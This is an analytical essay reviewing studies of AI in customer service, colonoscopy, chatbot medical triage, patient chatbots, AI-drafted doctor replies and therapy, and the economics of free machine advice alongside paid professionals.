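Two randomised experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, measured service quality in more detail. In the first, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience over four weeks in January and February 2024. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and 18% never used it. Some apparently didn't want it, though workers sometimes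 avoid AI or hide their use of it to protect their standing.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant improved the conversation without giving agents any new means of solving the problem. Agents' typing time did not measurably change, but customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures, so the assistant may have reduced customers' effort more than agents'.

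The differences in effect between agents were much larger than the average effect. Among the fifth of agents with the worst previous ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81. Among the best fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 and increased repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. The best agents who used the assistant seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly as a result, although the estimated 27% increase in that time was not significant at the 5% level.

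Chance may explain part of this pattern. Agents with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, whatever tools they have. Comparing them with similar agents in the control group should remove this effect. But the estimated benefit for the weakest agents almost equals the raw improvement in their ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean equally weak agents without the assistant hardly improved, which is surprising.

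### When the AI talks to the customer

In the second Alibaba experiment, AI handled some customer chats itself, under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. The company classified about 6% of chats as standard enough for the AI. Workers in the treatment group supervised the AI in these chats and handled the rest themselves, while the control group handled all their chats themselves.

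The chats left wholly to humans became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09. Workers switched away from these customers less often, so they seem to have given them the attention that the AI saved. The chats that the AI could handle became about 15% shorter on average, but their ratings fell by 0.41. Repeat contacts did not change significantly in either group. Because the AI handled so few chats, the average rating over all chats did not change significantly.

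Wang and colleagues then matched each chat the AI had started with a similar chat in the control group. The table shows the differences by how the chat went, with changes in length converted from logarithms to exact percentages.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a technical problem and a worker took over | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
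| The worker stepped in before any flag | 12% | +10% | No clear change | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an upset customer and a worker took over | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Workers could rescue a chat with a technical problem, though it took longer than if they had handled it from the start. They did much worse with upset customers. They also tried less hard with these customers, offering fewer solutions and sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. The effort model would predict this if workers think an upset customer will give a bad rating whatever they do.

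However, the comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the customer and the worker, but could not match on how angry the customer would become. Some customers whom the software flagged as upset would have been upset with a human too, but their matches in the control group were mostly ordinary customers. The fall of 0.41 for all chats that the AI could handle is more reliable because it rests on the random assignment of workers.

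### Diagnosis

Double counting may be a particular danger in radiology, where the doctor and the software use the same image. According to Amin and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and co-authors found that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Neither result shows that the doctors looked less carefully or lost skill.

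The main evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to it.

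In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and only four of them improved.

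But the study compares two periods, and the software was not the only difference between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

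The colonoscopies done with AI also raise doubts, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before they had AI. In randomised trials, this kind of software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients had stayed the same, the rate should have risen, unless the doctors had become so inattentive that the software could not make up for it. A change in patients would explain both falls more simply.

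Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks good in trials partly because the doctors in them have got worse at working without it, though their own results fit either explanation.

If the fall was real, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and after AI was introduced they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. They probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI.

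### What later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Newer studies of colonoscopy have not confirmed that loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The figures are the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

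| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 31%, so a lasting fall of a few points is possible.

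Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone, as one would expect of a loss of attention. But the inexperienced doctors in their study gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

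Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the colonoscopies they did without AI, and the weaker ones did not change significantly. Like the Polish doctors, they were still using AI for other patients, so this study challenges the Polish result more directly than the Norwegian study does. But it was not randomised, and three years of extra experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

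AI might help trainees build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

### Where the saved effort goes

When a customer service agent finishes a chat sooner, they can use the time to help another customer, so reduced effort can be worthwhile even if quality falls a little. A doctor who looks less carefully during a colonoscopy gives the patient worse care without freeing time for anyone else, because the camera still has to travel the length of the bowel. In the Norwegian study, doctors took longer with the AI than without it.

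Even in customer service, the benefit to customers depends on how the employer assigns work. Alibaba did not change how it assigned chats during the second experiment, and workers handled about as many at once as before, so they could give the saved attention to their existing customers. If Alibaba had given each worker more chats, customers who needed a human would probably have lost the improvement, though people waiting might have got an answer sooner.

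Employers also have to decide who supervises the AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might notice upset customers earlier. But these supervisors would stop handling ordinary cases from start to finish, so their skills might fade. They would also spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed. Workers who both supervise the AI and handle their own cases stay in practice but may step in too late.

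Loss of skill and loss of attention need different remedies. Practice without the machine should preserve skill, and Aouad and colleagues recommend extra training where a shortage of skill would be serious. Practice may not restore attention, since the Polish doctors had plenty of practice. For tasks such as reading scans, a hospital could hide the software's marks until the doctor has recorded an opinion. That would give the doctor a reason to look properly, but would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

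## Clients who consult a machine before or instead of a professional

Clients can also use a machine themselves before they contact a professional. Someone with a rash can describe it to a chatbot on Sunday evening and decide whether to see a doctor on Monday. The answer may lead them to skip a visit they had planned (diversion) or schedule one they had not planned (referral).

Overly cautious advice from a machine leads to unnecessary doctor visits, while overly reassuring advice prevents visits, including some that people needed.

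Suppose 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 100 of them need a doctor. Without the chatbot, 70 of those 100 would have seen one, and so would 250 people who don't need to. The table shows what happens if everyone follows the chatbot's advice.

| Chatbot | Visits by people who need a doctor | Visits by people who don't | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70 | 250 | 320 |
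| Always right | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Too cautious: sends everyone who needs a doctor and half of the rest | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Too reassuring: sends half of those who need a doctor and nobody else | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A chatbot that is always right cuts visits by more than two thirds, even though it refers 30 people who would have stayed at home. A chatbot that refers everyone who needs a doctor increases total visits only if it also refers more than 24% of the people who don't. Missing some of the serious cases changes the total much less, because there are few of them, and its main effect is on patients' safety. Doctors' workload therefore depends mostly on how often the chatbot is too cautious.

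The 24% threshold stays the same if only some people follow the advice, as long as they follow advice to go as often as advice to stay home. But a visit takes time and often money, so people probably follow advice to stay home more readily, which would make diversion larger than estimated in the table.

### Errors in both directions

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested its advice on how urgently to seek care and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. Three doctors decided how urgent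 each case was.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did in more than half of the emergencies. It also recommended a doctor's appointment 64.8% of the time when the right advice was to stay at home, according to *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, a post on the physician Kristen Panthagani's blog youcanknowthings.

In the example above, sending 64.8% of the people who don't need a doctor to see one would more than double visits. But the 60 cases are not a sample of what people ask. If most real questions are about mild colds and sore muscles, the chatbot might recommend a doctor much less often.

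The figure for emergencies is based on few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in four of the 60 cases. Two described worsening asthma and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of the 64 versions of these four cases, or 51.6%.

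In the basic versions, the machine made one mistake in four, advising an asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That advice could be fatal. But because it would delay the visit and move it out of the emergency department rather than prevent it, a count of visits might not show the error.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the basic versions to six other AI models. The models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of answers when they had to choose from four lettered options, as in the original test. This rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, three models did better when they answered freely. They were right 100% of the time, compared with at most 24% when they had to choose a letter.

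The format of a test can therefore change a model's measured error rate a great deal, in either direction. In 60% of their free answers to the four emergencies, the models made more urgent action depend on something the patient should first check or report. A single-message test can't show what the patient would do next.

Models also differ in which mistake they make more often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 4.7% of 150 responses and too urgent in 5.3%. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 7.3%. A clinic could therefore see more or fewer patients because people in its area switched chatbots.

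None of these tests observed real patients, who may ignore the advice. The results also need to be compared with the help patients would otherwise have. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks human clinicians are still better at triage in real situations. But for the person with a rash on Sunday evening, the alternative to a chatbot is often their own guess, which may be worse than the judgment of either a chatbot or a clinician.

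### Skipped visits are not a net effect

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor, 56% had used it after seeing one, and 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit.

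The 14% covers only skipped visits, and Raynes and Maese give no matching figure for visits the AI prompted. Out of 100 recent users, 14 skipped at least one visit and 59 did research before one. If a quarter of those 59 would not otherwise have gone, and nobody skipped more than one visit, the extra visits would offset the skipped ones. If all 59 would have gone anyway, the AI reduced visits overall.

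Some people who skip a visit may only be postponing it. A man who stays home with back pain in November may see a doctor in January, after the survey has ended.

Raynes and Maese estimate from their survey that 14 million American adults skipped a visit, which seems too high. They also report that only 25% of adults, or about 67 million people, had ever used AI for health information. Even if all of them were recent users, 14% of them would be about 9 million.

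For people who could not have afforded a doctor, AI did not replace a visit. Among users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Referring these users to a doctor doesn't work well, because it doesn't help them pay for the visit.

People also gave reasons besides cost. About 21% of recent users said they had turned to AI because a doctor or other provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. Many of them could presumably have seen a doctor but chose not to, so a good chatbot could divert such people from doctors even where care is free.

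### A chatbot before the appointment

Patients who still see a doctor may get different care if they have consulted a machine first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested this at a large public hospital in the Chinese province of Sichuan in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, some were randomly given a link to a free medical chatbot. The experiment covers 11,666 completed visits, half of them by patients with the link. Those patients used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

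The chatbot recommended tests more freely than medicines. When it mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without any warning 94.5% of the time, but it attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

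The patients' care changed in the same direction. The effects below are for everyone who got the link, whether or not they used it.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed a medicine | 87% | −4.6 |
| Doctor ordered a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 |
| Patient returned within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 |
| Patient was very satisfied (survey) | 86% | −3.2 |
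| Patient intended to follow all the advice (survey) | 87% | −4.1 |

The effects on prescriptions and tests are very unlikely to be due to chance. Spending on medicines fell a little and spending on tests seemed to rise, so total spending hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by 27 percentage points and increased tests by 16. These estimates assume the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored the chatbot. But the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use it, which may have led some to prepare in other ways or ask a different AI. A fall of 27 points is also surprisingly large, since about four in five conversations had only one message and one reply. The estimated effects of the offer itself are more reliable.

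Doctors still had a lot of influence over the result. The offer raised testing by 9.4 percentage points among doctors who said that medical knowledge patients get elsewhere is very helpful, compared with 0.7 among the others. The doctors did not change how they treated patients without the chatbot, and the effect on their practice disappeared when the experiment ended.

Chen and colleagues argue that the chatbot's caution about medicines comes partly from developers' fear of being sued. A developer might be liable for a harmful drug recommendation but not for an unnecessary test, which the patient or the health system pays for. The researchers also gave the patients' first messages to six other models. All six recommended tests freely, but the share of medicine recommendations without a warning ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers reason that this share would vary less if the models were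 neutrally summarizing the medical evidence.

The variation between models suggests that developers' choices matter, but it can't show which model is appropriately cautious. There are good medical reasons for a chatbot that can't examine anyone to be careful about drugs. Part of the variation also comes from the classification, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations without a warning.

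The evidence on compliance and satisfaction is weaker. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. The fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant. The offer reduced patients' stated intention to comply, but hospital records show that those with the link bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others.

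Patients may have become more willing to question their doctors. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients, found that they used chatbots to negotiate decisions with clinicians as well as to understand medical terms. Questioning doctors more could lower compliance and still be good for patients, if the doctors had been prescribing too much.

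The Chinese experiment is weak evidence on whether chatbots replace doctors, because patients had already booked and paid for an appointment before they got the link. The study therefore left out anyone who used a chatbot instead of booking. Patients with and without the link kept their appointments equally often, but both groups had a good reason to go because they had already paid.

From October to December, patients who had been offered the chatbot made about 1% fewer visits than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% fewer to 6% more. But their links had expired months earlier and most had never used them, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect on the few who did. The fall in visits within two weeks comes closest to evidence of diversion, but it was only marginally significant, and it was not significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among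 patients of the same doctor.

A hospital could test whether the chatbot diverts people from booking appointments. It could show the chatbot link to a random half of the people who open its booking page, before they choose a time, and compare booking rates between the two halves.

### When a machine drafts the doctor's reply

Many American patients write to their doctors through a hospital's website, and some hospitals now use AI to draft replies. This is a hybrid service, because a clinician can edit or ignore the draft. Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026), in *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, compared 267 hospitals that adopted such a system with 747 that did not in 2023. Using difference-in-differences, they estimate that the system reduced hospital visits by 12.5% and made the median stay 12.2% longer. They suggest that the messages settle simple problems, so the patients who still come in are sicker.

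Patients made 12.5% fewer visits, which is clear crowding-out, but the time per visit rose by 12.2%. The total time patients spent in hospital may therefore have fallen by only about 2% (0.875 × 1.122 = 0.98).

This is only a rough indication, because total time depends on the mean stay, not the median. Suppose eight patients stay for 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 hours, a total of 28 hours with a median of 2.5. If one of the one-hour patients gets an answer by message instead, visits fall by 12.5% and the median rises by 20%, to 3 hours, even though no remaining patient stays longer. Multiplying the two effects suggests that total time rises by 5%, but it falls from 28 hours to 27.

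Patients' time is also different from staff time. A longer stay may mean more care or more waiting, and the calculation leaves out the time clinicians spend reading and answering messages.

A fall of one visit in eight is hard to believe given how little some clinicians use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and replies became about 7% faster. If staff at the 267 hospitals were similar, the system would have to prevent a great many visits even though staff ignored most of its drafts.

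Hospitals that bought the system early may have been expanding other online services at the same time, which could have reduced visits regardless of the AI. Wu and colleagues checked their results with an instrumental variable, but the value of that check depends on the instrument. The earlier study by Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch, in which doctors wrote their own replies, found that online messages increased office visits by 6%. The AI may explain the difference, but so may the type of visit, since the earlier study covered doctors' offices rather than hospitals.

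### Chatbots beside therapy

Psychotherapy is a hard case because so much of it is conversation. A patient who needs a blood test or antibiotics must still see a doctor, but a chatbot can discuss a client's week at any hour. Companion chatbots mostly compete with unpaid company, but a chatbot that someone uses as a therapist competes with a professional who charges by the session.

Many clients seem to consult both a machine and a professional. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026. *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026) reports that more than three quarters had patients who used AI for mental health support, including self-diagnosis and companionship. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 35% had patients who used it as an additional therapist.

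These are shares of psychologists, and the shares of patients could be far smaller. Suppose each psychologist has 30 patients, knows which of them use AI, and is equally likely to have such patients. Then 35% of psychologists would have at least one patient with an AI therapist even if only 1.4% of patients had one. Psychologists probably don't know about all their patients' AI use, so the true share may be higher.

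The survey also can't measure diversion, because it covers only people in therapy. It misses clients who left therapy for a chatbot and people who used a chatbot and never looked for a therapist. Referral is just as hard to measure, because if a chatbot persuaded someone to start therapy, the psychologist would report only that the patient uses AI.

Only 24% of the psychologists who completed the survey expected patients to prefer chatbots to human professionals one day. Psychologists know a lot about what therapy involves, but they also have a stake in the answer, and fewer than 6% of those invited responded.

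Users can describe AI as a supplement to therapy even when it is a substitute in the economic sense, meaning that they use less therapy because of it. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, analysed 5,126 posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit. Most users saw AI as a supplement to therapy, according to Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*. But a client who starts talking to a chatbot between sessions might go from seeing her therapist every week to every two weeks, and still honestly say that the chatbot supplements her therapy.

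If someone on a waiting list takes the hour that a client frees by using a chatbot, the therapist loses no work and more people are in therapy as a result.

ChatGPT Health was supposed to show users at high risk of suicide an alert directing them to a crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that in the *Nature Medicine* test, the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described specific plans to harm themselves. In one case, according to youcanknowthings, it appeared every time until the researchers added normal lab results to the description. A client who also has a therapist may still get help at the next session, but for someone who talks only to a chatbot, the alert may be the only prompt to contact a person.

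## Free machine advice beside paid human advice

An hour with a therapist costs money, while most chatbots are free. Free chatbots attract people who would not have paid anything, either because they have little money or because their question seems too small to be worth a fee. Some users would otherwise have paid a person, so the paid service loses them. Others would have consulted nobody, so the paid service loses nothing when they use a chatbot, and it gains a few of them who find out that they need a person.

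### The break-even referral rate

Suppose a human service has 1,000 paying clients. A free machine appears and 20% of them switch to it, so the service loses 200. Another 5,000 people who would have consulted nobody also use the machine, and a share *r* of them go on to pay for a person. The human service ends up with more clients only if 5,000 × *r* is more than 200, which means that *r* must exceed 4%. In general, if a share *d* of *N* paying clients divert and the machine attracts *M* new users, the break-even rate is

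*r* = *d* × *N* ÷ *M*

At a rate of 2%, the service gains 100 clients and is left with 900, a tenth fewer than it had before. The crowd-out ratio is only about 2%, because the machine has 5,200 users. A free machine can therefore seriously damage a human service even when the crowd-out ratio looks negligible.

The rate *r* counts only people who pay a human adviser, a much smaller group than the people the machine advises to see one. If the machine advises 20% of its new users to see a person and one in five of those pays for it, *r* is exactly 4%. The threshold is lower for hours than for clients if the machine takes the easy cases. If each lost client needed 15 minutes and each referred client needs 30, human hours rise once *r* exceeds 2%.

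The table shows how the threshold moves with the price of the human service and the quality of the machine. The inputs are invented.

| Situation | Paying clients who divert | New users of the machine | Share who must go on to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 5,000 | 4% |
| Cheaper human service | 10% | 5,000 | 2% |
| Dearer human service | 30% | 5,000 | 6% |
| Better machine that attracts more new users | 40% | 8,000 | 5% |
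| Better machine with no new users left to attract | 40% | 5,000 | 8% |

A higher price for human advice gives paying clients more reason to switch to the free machine, and makes the people the machine refers less likely to pay. Suppose the machine refers 10% of its new users to a person. If a visit costs £40 and half of those referred pay, the service gains 250 clients and loses 200. If a visit costs £80, and only a quarter of those referred pay while 30% of existing clients switch to the machine, it gains 125 and loses 300.

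A better machine probably makes crowding-out more likely, because it draws away more paying clients and answers more of the new users' questions without human help. It may also be better at spotting people who need a doctor and don't know it, but there are usually few of them, as in the earlier example of people asking about symptoms.

### When one firm sells both

Who owns the machine affects the advice it is likely to give, though it doesn't change the arithmetic. A firm that has only a chatbot gains nothing by sending a user elsewhere unless it receives a commission, but a firm that also sells human advice earns money from every referral. Some investment companies offer both automated and hybrid services in this way.

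Such a firm may open a free tier even if it expects fewer than 4% of new users to pay. If it has already lost the 200 clients to a rival's free chatbot, any client its own chatbot brings in is a gain, as long as the fee covers the cost of running the free service.

The firm also has a reason to refer too many people. If making its chatbot more alarming raises the share who go on to pay from 3% to 8%, a loss of 50 clients becomes a gain of 200, although nobody's health has changed. Patients can't easily tell whether they needed the referral, because it is a credence good, like the treatment that follows. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) warns that platforms' incentives can lead them to put a patient's intention to buy before proper medical checks, and that patients often can't tell whether they are dealing with a doctor or an AI. So a rise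 in human consultations after a firm adds a free chatbot isn't necessarily good for patients.

### Cheap and free answers from doctors

Most of the evidence on cheaper tiers comes from services in which a doctor gives the cheap or free answer. It can show whether using one tier leads people to use another, but it is only indirect evidence about machines.

*On-Demand Healthcare Platforms*, a paper in the journal Information Systems Research, covers a Chinese platform that let patients pay to ask a doctor a question before deciding whether to seek more care. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues compared 5,442 users who bought an answer with 5,442 similar users who did not. They estimate that the service increased purchases of online consultations by 2%, offline appointments by 4.3% and spending on online consultations by 6.6%. The service was neither free nor automated, but an answer cost less than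 a full visit, according to *The Chat Will See You Now*, an account of the research by the business school Texas McCombs.

The percentages seem to come from differences in logarithms, which can mislead when most users book nothing in a typical month. In plain counts, users who bought an answer made 0.067 more appointments a month than similar users, or about one more for every 15 people. They also bought 0.033 more online consultations, or about one more for every 30. These effects are large for people who had averaged 0.11 appointments the month before.

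The answers may not have caused all of these visits. People usually ask a doctor about a symptom because they have one, and the researchers could match users on age, past visits and browsing but not on whether they had a new symptom. The effect on appointments was largest straight after the purchase and had vanished by the third period. It would fade this way if the same illness prompted both the question and the appointment, but also if the answer prompted the appointment.

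Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly gave users discount coupons of different sizes. The coupons hardly changed how many people bought an answer, so the experiment can't settle the question. They found marginally significant effects in a smaller matched sample, but they chose that sample partly by who had bought an answer, which undoes some of the randomisation.

A doctor who gives a cheap answer does not always get the work that results from it. Users bought more online consultations from the same doctor, but they also went to other doctors, who tended to be more senior. *Should Doctors Open Online Consultation Services?*, another study of Chinese doctors, found that those who began to offer online consultations got more offline appointments themselves.

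On a second platform, doctors gave the free consultations as well as the paid ones. On 26 January 2020, as Covid spread from Wuhan, the platform set aside 5 million yuan to pay doctors 5 yuan for each free consultation. It assigned patients seeking free consultations to a doctor in the right field, while paying patients could choose their doctor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate in *Does Free Consultation Promotion Affect Paid Consultations?* that doctors who took part went on to have 31.5% more paid consultations than similar doctors who did not. The effect shrank over the following weeks but remained positive.

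The sign of the effect is probably right for the doctors who took part, but the size is doubtful. A doctor whose clinic had closed because of Covid had time for more free and paid work online, which would have looked like an effect of the promotion. The study also compares doctors with one another, so it can't show how much the whole market grew. If two doctors each have 100 paying patients, and 14 patients move from the one who gives no free consultations to the one who does, the second doctor ends up with about a third more paying patients than the first, but the platform's total stays the same.

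The researchers think patients bought paid consultations partly because they had tried a free one. Their main evidence is that the share of patients who later paid was 12 percentage points higher for doctors who took part. But they measured this share differently in the two groups. For doctors who took part, it was the share of patients with a free consultation who later paid, and for the others it was the share of visitors to the doctor's web page who paid. Someone who has just talked to a doctor is more likely to pay that doctor than someone who has only looked at a page, with or without a promotion.

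Free advice may also be less effective at winning clients when it comes from a machine. A doctor who answers a question for free shows the patient what a paid consultation would be like. A chatbot's answer may persuade the patient to trust the chatbot, but it gives little idea of how good the doctor is.

### A machine in the free forum

*Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026) examines a Chinese counselling site where patients can post in free forums or pay for private sessions. Licensed counsellors reply in the forums without pay, partly to attract clients. In February 2023 the site added an AI agent that replied automatically in one of its two main forums. The agent wrote nearly 100 times as many replies a week as the average counsellor, and its replies were about as long.

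Patients posted more in that forum afterwards, although some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have posted in the other one. Counsellors also replied more, but the increase was tiny. Compared with the same weeks of 2022, it was very roughly one extra reply per counsellor every six months. Compared with counsellors on a rival site that had no AI, the increase was about a quarter as large and only marginally significant. The comparison with the rival site is probably more reliable, because parts of China were under Covid lockdown in 2022.

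The effect on paid sessions differed between counsellors. Those active in the free forum kept or gained paying clients, while inactive counsellors lost clients. Zhang, Zheng and Yan conclude that AI and counsellors complement each other on a site like this.

That conclusion depends on how many counsellors were in each group. In an average week, about 1.4% of the counsellors in the study replied in the forum that had the AI. If 10 counsellors in 100 each gain one session a week and the other 90 each lose a fifth of a session, the site sells eight fewer sessions a week. The AI would then have crowded out paid counselling overall while helping the most visible counsellors. Active counsellors may also have been trying hardest to build a practice, in which case some of their gains would have come without the AI.

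### Free online doctors in Sweden

The clearest estimate of how a zero price affects human visits comes from Sweden, where humans again provided the free service. From 2016, private companies offered chat or video consultations with doctors. Patients in Stockholm and Västra Götaland paid nothing until they turned 20 and about €25 per consultation after that. Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson (2021), in *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away?*, compared people just under 20 with people just over 20, who should otherwise be similar.

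Other things also change at 20, such as patients in Västra Götaland starting to pay for ordinary visits. The researchers therefore measured the change in visits at 20 for an older group, who reached that age before online doctors were available, and subtracted it from the change for the younger group.

The fee halved online consultations, a drop of 0.15 per person a year. In-person visits to doctors rose by 0.067 per person a year relative to the older group. By the same estimates, making online doctors free would lead 1,000 young people to have about 150 more online consultations and 67 fewer in-person visits a year, a crowd-out ratio of 45%. The 95% confidence interval excludes both 0 and 100%. The ratio was lower for women and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

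The remaining 55% includes both new care and problems that a nurse or midwife would otherwise have handled, according to Ellegård and colleagues. In Sweden, for example, midwives normally prescribe contraceptives, but on the app doctors do. University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors*, a press release about the version published in The Economic Journal, describes the 55% only as care that would not have taken place without easy access. Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026) reports that online consultations replaced visits to doctors most often for respiratory infections, and less often for skin problems and reproductive health. The apps may therefore have displaced some work by nurses and midwives that the 45% leaves out.

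The estimate also applies only to consultations that people give up when they cost €25. Young people who would pay the fee may have more serious problems and might replace an in-person visit more often.

Online consultations can also lead to in-person visits. Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels found that in Sweden they increased emergency department visits and in-person follow-ups, which on average fully offset the savings from the cheaper consultation. Among patients with no hospital stay or emergency visit in the past three years, who made up 58% of the sample, an online consultation still saved about half the cost of an in-person one. *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* found that telemedicine users in Stockholm increased their later use of care more than matched patients did, mostly within a month.

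### Older and newer American evidence

An older American study, *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood and colleagues, 2017), found much less replacement. It used insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for respiratory illnesses such as coughs and sore throats. It estimated that 12% of online visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new, so annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per user.

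Ellegård and colleagues think that studies of this kind underestimate replacement. Claims data can show that two patients had the same medical history, but not that one of them had a fever that day. The patient with the fever is more likely to use the online service, but would also have been more likely to see a doctor if the service had not existed. Comparing the two therefore overestimates how many online visits add to other care instead of replacing it. The Swedish study avoids this problem because turning 20 does not make people more likely to fall ill.

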